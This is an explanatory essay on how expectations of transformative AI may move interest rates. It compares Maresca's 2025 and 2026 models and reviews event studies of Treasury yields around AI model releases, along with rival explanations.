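People who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save, but the effect on interest rates depends on what they can buy with their savings. In Maresca's 2025 model, every household can buy capital and compete for AI labor. In a second paper, from April 2026, he considers workers who can't, and gets the opposite result. TAI "can lower interest rates even as it dramatically accelerates growth," according to the abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

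### Workers who can only buy bonds

The second model separates people who own risky assets, such as shares, from workers who live on their wages and can't invest in those assets. TAI makes the owners richer and threatens the workers' incomes, so the workers save more and put their savings into safe bonds. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as calling this "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power." Interest rates then have to fall before anyone will borrow the extra money the workers want to lend.

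A small fear of losing wages is enough to produce a large effect. With the preferences from the 2025 paper and ordinary growth, the interest rate is 2.8%. If workers also see a 2% chance that TAI arrives next year and cuts their consumption in half, the rate falls to about 0.7%. (These numbers only illustrate the mechanism and don't come from Maresca's calibration.)

In Maresca's baseline calibration, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the average return on shares minus the return on safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. So faster growth raises the return on capital in this model, but only shareholders receive it.

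If many people borrowed at close to zero to buy shares that return 20%, their borrowing would push the interest rate back up, so the rate can stay low only if something prevents or discourages this. Lenders might limit how much shareholders can borrow, or shares might be so risky that people who already have most of their wealth in them don't want more. Chow and colleagues argued that inequality matters little because rich investors dominate the bond market, but that argument fails if either obstacle is strong enough that workers determine the price of bonds instead.

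Long-term yields also fall in the 2026 model, but only slightly. This holds at every maturity, even if Maresca assumes very fast AI adoption. He therefore advises caution about using long-term yields to infer whether markets expect TAI. On this view, the low real rates of 2021 and 2022 are compatible with investors having thought TAI was close.

### How the two models differ

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
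|---|---|---|
| Households | All identical | Some own risky assets, others depend on wages |
| What workers can buy | Capital and bonds | No risky assets |
| Who gains from automation | Whoever has the most capital when TAI arrives | Owners of risky assets |
| Growth before and after TAI | 1.8% and 30% | 2% and 11% |
| Interest rate | 10–16% for one year, before TAI | Near zero |
| Return on capital compared with safe bonds | Lower | Higher by over 20 points |

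People save more in both models for much the same reason. But in the 2025 model they can invest in capital instead of bonds, so bonds have to pay a competitive return. Workers in the 2026 model can save only in bonds, so they accept almost no interest. The difference in growth rates probably matters much less, since growth after TAI has little effect on the one-year rate in the 2025 model.

Maresca writes, in a passage that Blockworks quotes, that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities," and he doesn't regard the second as a correction of the first. His description is reasonable for the papers' two extreme assumptions about who can buy capital, but their interest rates aren't limits. The 2025 model gives rates far above 16% if households think TAI is likely to arrive next year.

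A real economy would contain both kinds of saver. Many workers in rich countries can buy a stock index fund, and those who expect TAI might buy one instead of bonds, which would move them from the second model toward the first. Workers who spend everything they earn can't save much in shares or bonds, even if they fear TAI. The 2026 result depends on a large group of people who have money to save but won't or can't put it into shares.

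### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors take TAI seriously, news about AI progress should move government bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi looked for such movements around each of 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. The dates run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and more than half fall in 2025.

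Treasury yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop. Most of the declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. This could be because some outsiders see models early. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-4.5 a week before its public release.

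Bond yields move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real movements with what chance would produce. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real releases. This test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random, which would be wrong if one company's release led its rivals to hurry theirs. So in another test, they kept the real dates and shifted the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This test needs extra data at the end of the sample, so it leaves out the eight releases after early July 2025.

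Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the release, as it did for 17, or later, as it did for 13. The table gives the probability of seeing yield movements at least as extreme as the real ones if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many maturities at once. Each window covers the stated number of trading days on both sides of the release.

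| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for releases that brought the forecast date forward, but weak for the longer window when all releases are counted together. Over the shorter window, yields fell more around releases that moved the Metaculus date further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year inflation-linked bonds. This correlation was much weaker and no longer significant over the longer window.

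The result does not depend on any single release. The decline around good-news releases remains when any three dates are left out, although some combinations make it insignificant. At long maturities, it also remains when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Their earlier version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and the good-news releases of 2025 also showed declines.

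Oddly, though, yields didn't rise when the forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases and 1.3 points around the others. Nearly all of these changes happened in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters soon put the probability above 95%, which left it little room to rise.

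### Which model do the falls support?

The direction of the movements is a problem for the 2025 paper because earlier TAI should raise interest rates in its model, especially short-term ones. Yet one-year Treasury yields also fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward. One possible explanation is that, unlike the households in Maresca's model, most people in 2023 or 2025 didn't expect TAI. In that case, the evidence wouldn't count against the model, but the model would be of little use for understanding bond yields until beliefs had changed a great deal.

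The 2026 model implies small declines in yields. But Andrews and Farboodi published their first draft in July 2025, nine months before the date on Maresca's second paper, so the model explains a pattern that was already known. Andrews and Farboodi's data also don't show whether worried workers were buying the bonds. Total trading in Treasury bonds didn't change noticeably around the AI model releases.

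Share prices don't resolve the question either. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the AI companies use. If news about AI shifts wealth toward shareholders, good news about profits might raise share prices, but a higher equity premium lowers them because investors demand a larger return to hold the same shares. In the 2026 model, these two effects could cancel out.

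The main reason to model different kinds of households is that the single-household theory has strange implications. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that greater uncertainty played little role in the declines. The remaining explanations are slower expected growth or a lower chance of either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. With a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to see why investors would expect slower growth each time AI turned out better than they thought.

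The alternative is that each release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, which adds up to 2.9 points over all the releases. Their estimate would then have to have started at 2.9% or higher. Andrews and Farboodi tested this explanation by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its risk should move both prices by the same percentage and leave the ratio between them unchanged. At long maturities the ratio rose, so changes in this risk can't be the full explanation.

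The effect of AI on interest rates seems to depend on who owns it. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), which builds on their first draft, found that yields fell around releases of closed-weight models, which companies keep on their own computers. Yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, so that more people expect to be richer and want to borrow. Closed models would leave more of the gains with shareholders, as in Maresca's second paper. Maresca's 2025 model implies the opposite pattern, since more concentrated control of AI should intensify the race and raise rates.

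This reading is speculative, partly because there have been fewer important open-weight releases. Andrews and Farboodi got results similar to their main ones when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open-weight at the time, to their list of companies.

### Other reasons for low or falling yields

Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model in which AI shifts income toward capital owners, who save more as they get richer. Their savings eventually lower interest rates, even if nobody fears losing their wages. But while the AI capital is still being built, optimism raises the real interest rate, because investors have to postpone consumption to pay for it. The model therefore fits a fall in 30-year yields better than a fall in one-year yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found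 both around good-news releases.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose that AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so investors would demand less compensation for the risk that the government can't pay. Treasury yields could then fall without any change in the return on a truly safe bond, and the evidence would have no bearing on either of Maresca's models. But the price of insurance against a US default should also fall. Andrews and Farboodi found that five-year Treasury yields fell, but they found no clear pattern in the price of five-year default insurance.

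Nicholas Decker raises another objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). He points out that growth brings better and new products, as well as more of the old ones. If in ten years a dollar could buy a cure for a disease that has no treatment today, people might want to save that dollar even though they expected to be rich. Expecting TAI could then lower interest rates even without inequality.

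New goods have probably weakened the link between growth and interest rates in the past without reversing it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum makes this point in a discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* and concludes that low rates are still some evidence that most investors don't expect TAI soon. This reasoning seems right for ordinary growth, but it is less clear that it holds for a technology that might mainly produce things nobody can buy now.

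Uncertainty alone could keep interest rates from rising much. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the spending of large technology companies and the industry's forecasts to estimate the growth that investors should expect. Their estimate is long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk around it. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total growth by 2030.

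In their calibration, this raises the interest rate by only about half a point and the equity premium by about 3 points. If growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%, the interest rate would rise about 5 points under their assumption about how willing people are to move consumption between years, so risk cancels around nine-tenths of the effect. This looks like a milder version of the result in Maresca's second paper, with higher returns on shares and a nearly unchanged safe rate, but it doesn't require workers to be shut out of the stock market.

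### Real rates have risen anyway

US real rates have risen this decade despite the declines around AI releases. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) track four estimates of the neutral real rate that use bond prices. By September 2025, these estimates were 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points above their 2020 and 2021 lows. Judging by the average daily changes reported in the paper, the 10-year yield on inflation-linked bonds rose about 1.6 points between January 2020 and September 2025.

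Christensen and Rudebusch checked whether AI news caused the rise by adding up the changes in the neutral rate over the three days around each of 26 model releases. They used nearly the same dates as Andrews and Farboodi, but corrected the release date of Gemini 2.0 Flash by seven weeks. Their window is also shorter, so unrelated news is less likely to affect the result. Over these days, the neutral rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. The declines are barely statistically significant in three of the four estimates and not significant in the fourth.

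So the rise in real rates happened on days other than AI release days. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that news about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. They call the rest a puzzle. Expectations about AI could still have contributed if investors revised them gradually, as they read company earnings reports or used AI themselves.

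AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects TAI, because companies are now competing for money to build data centers. Horwich (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, describes this pressure as real but offset for now by lower housing investment.
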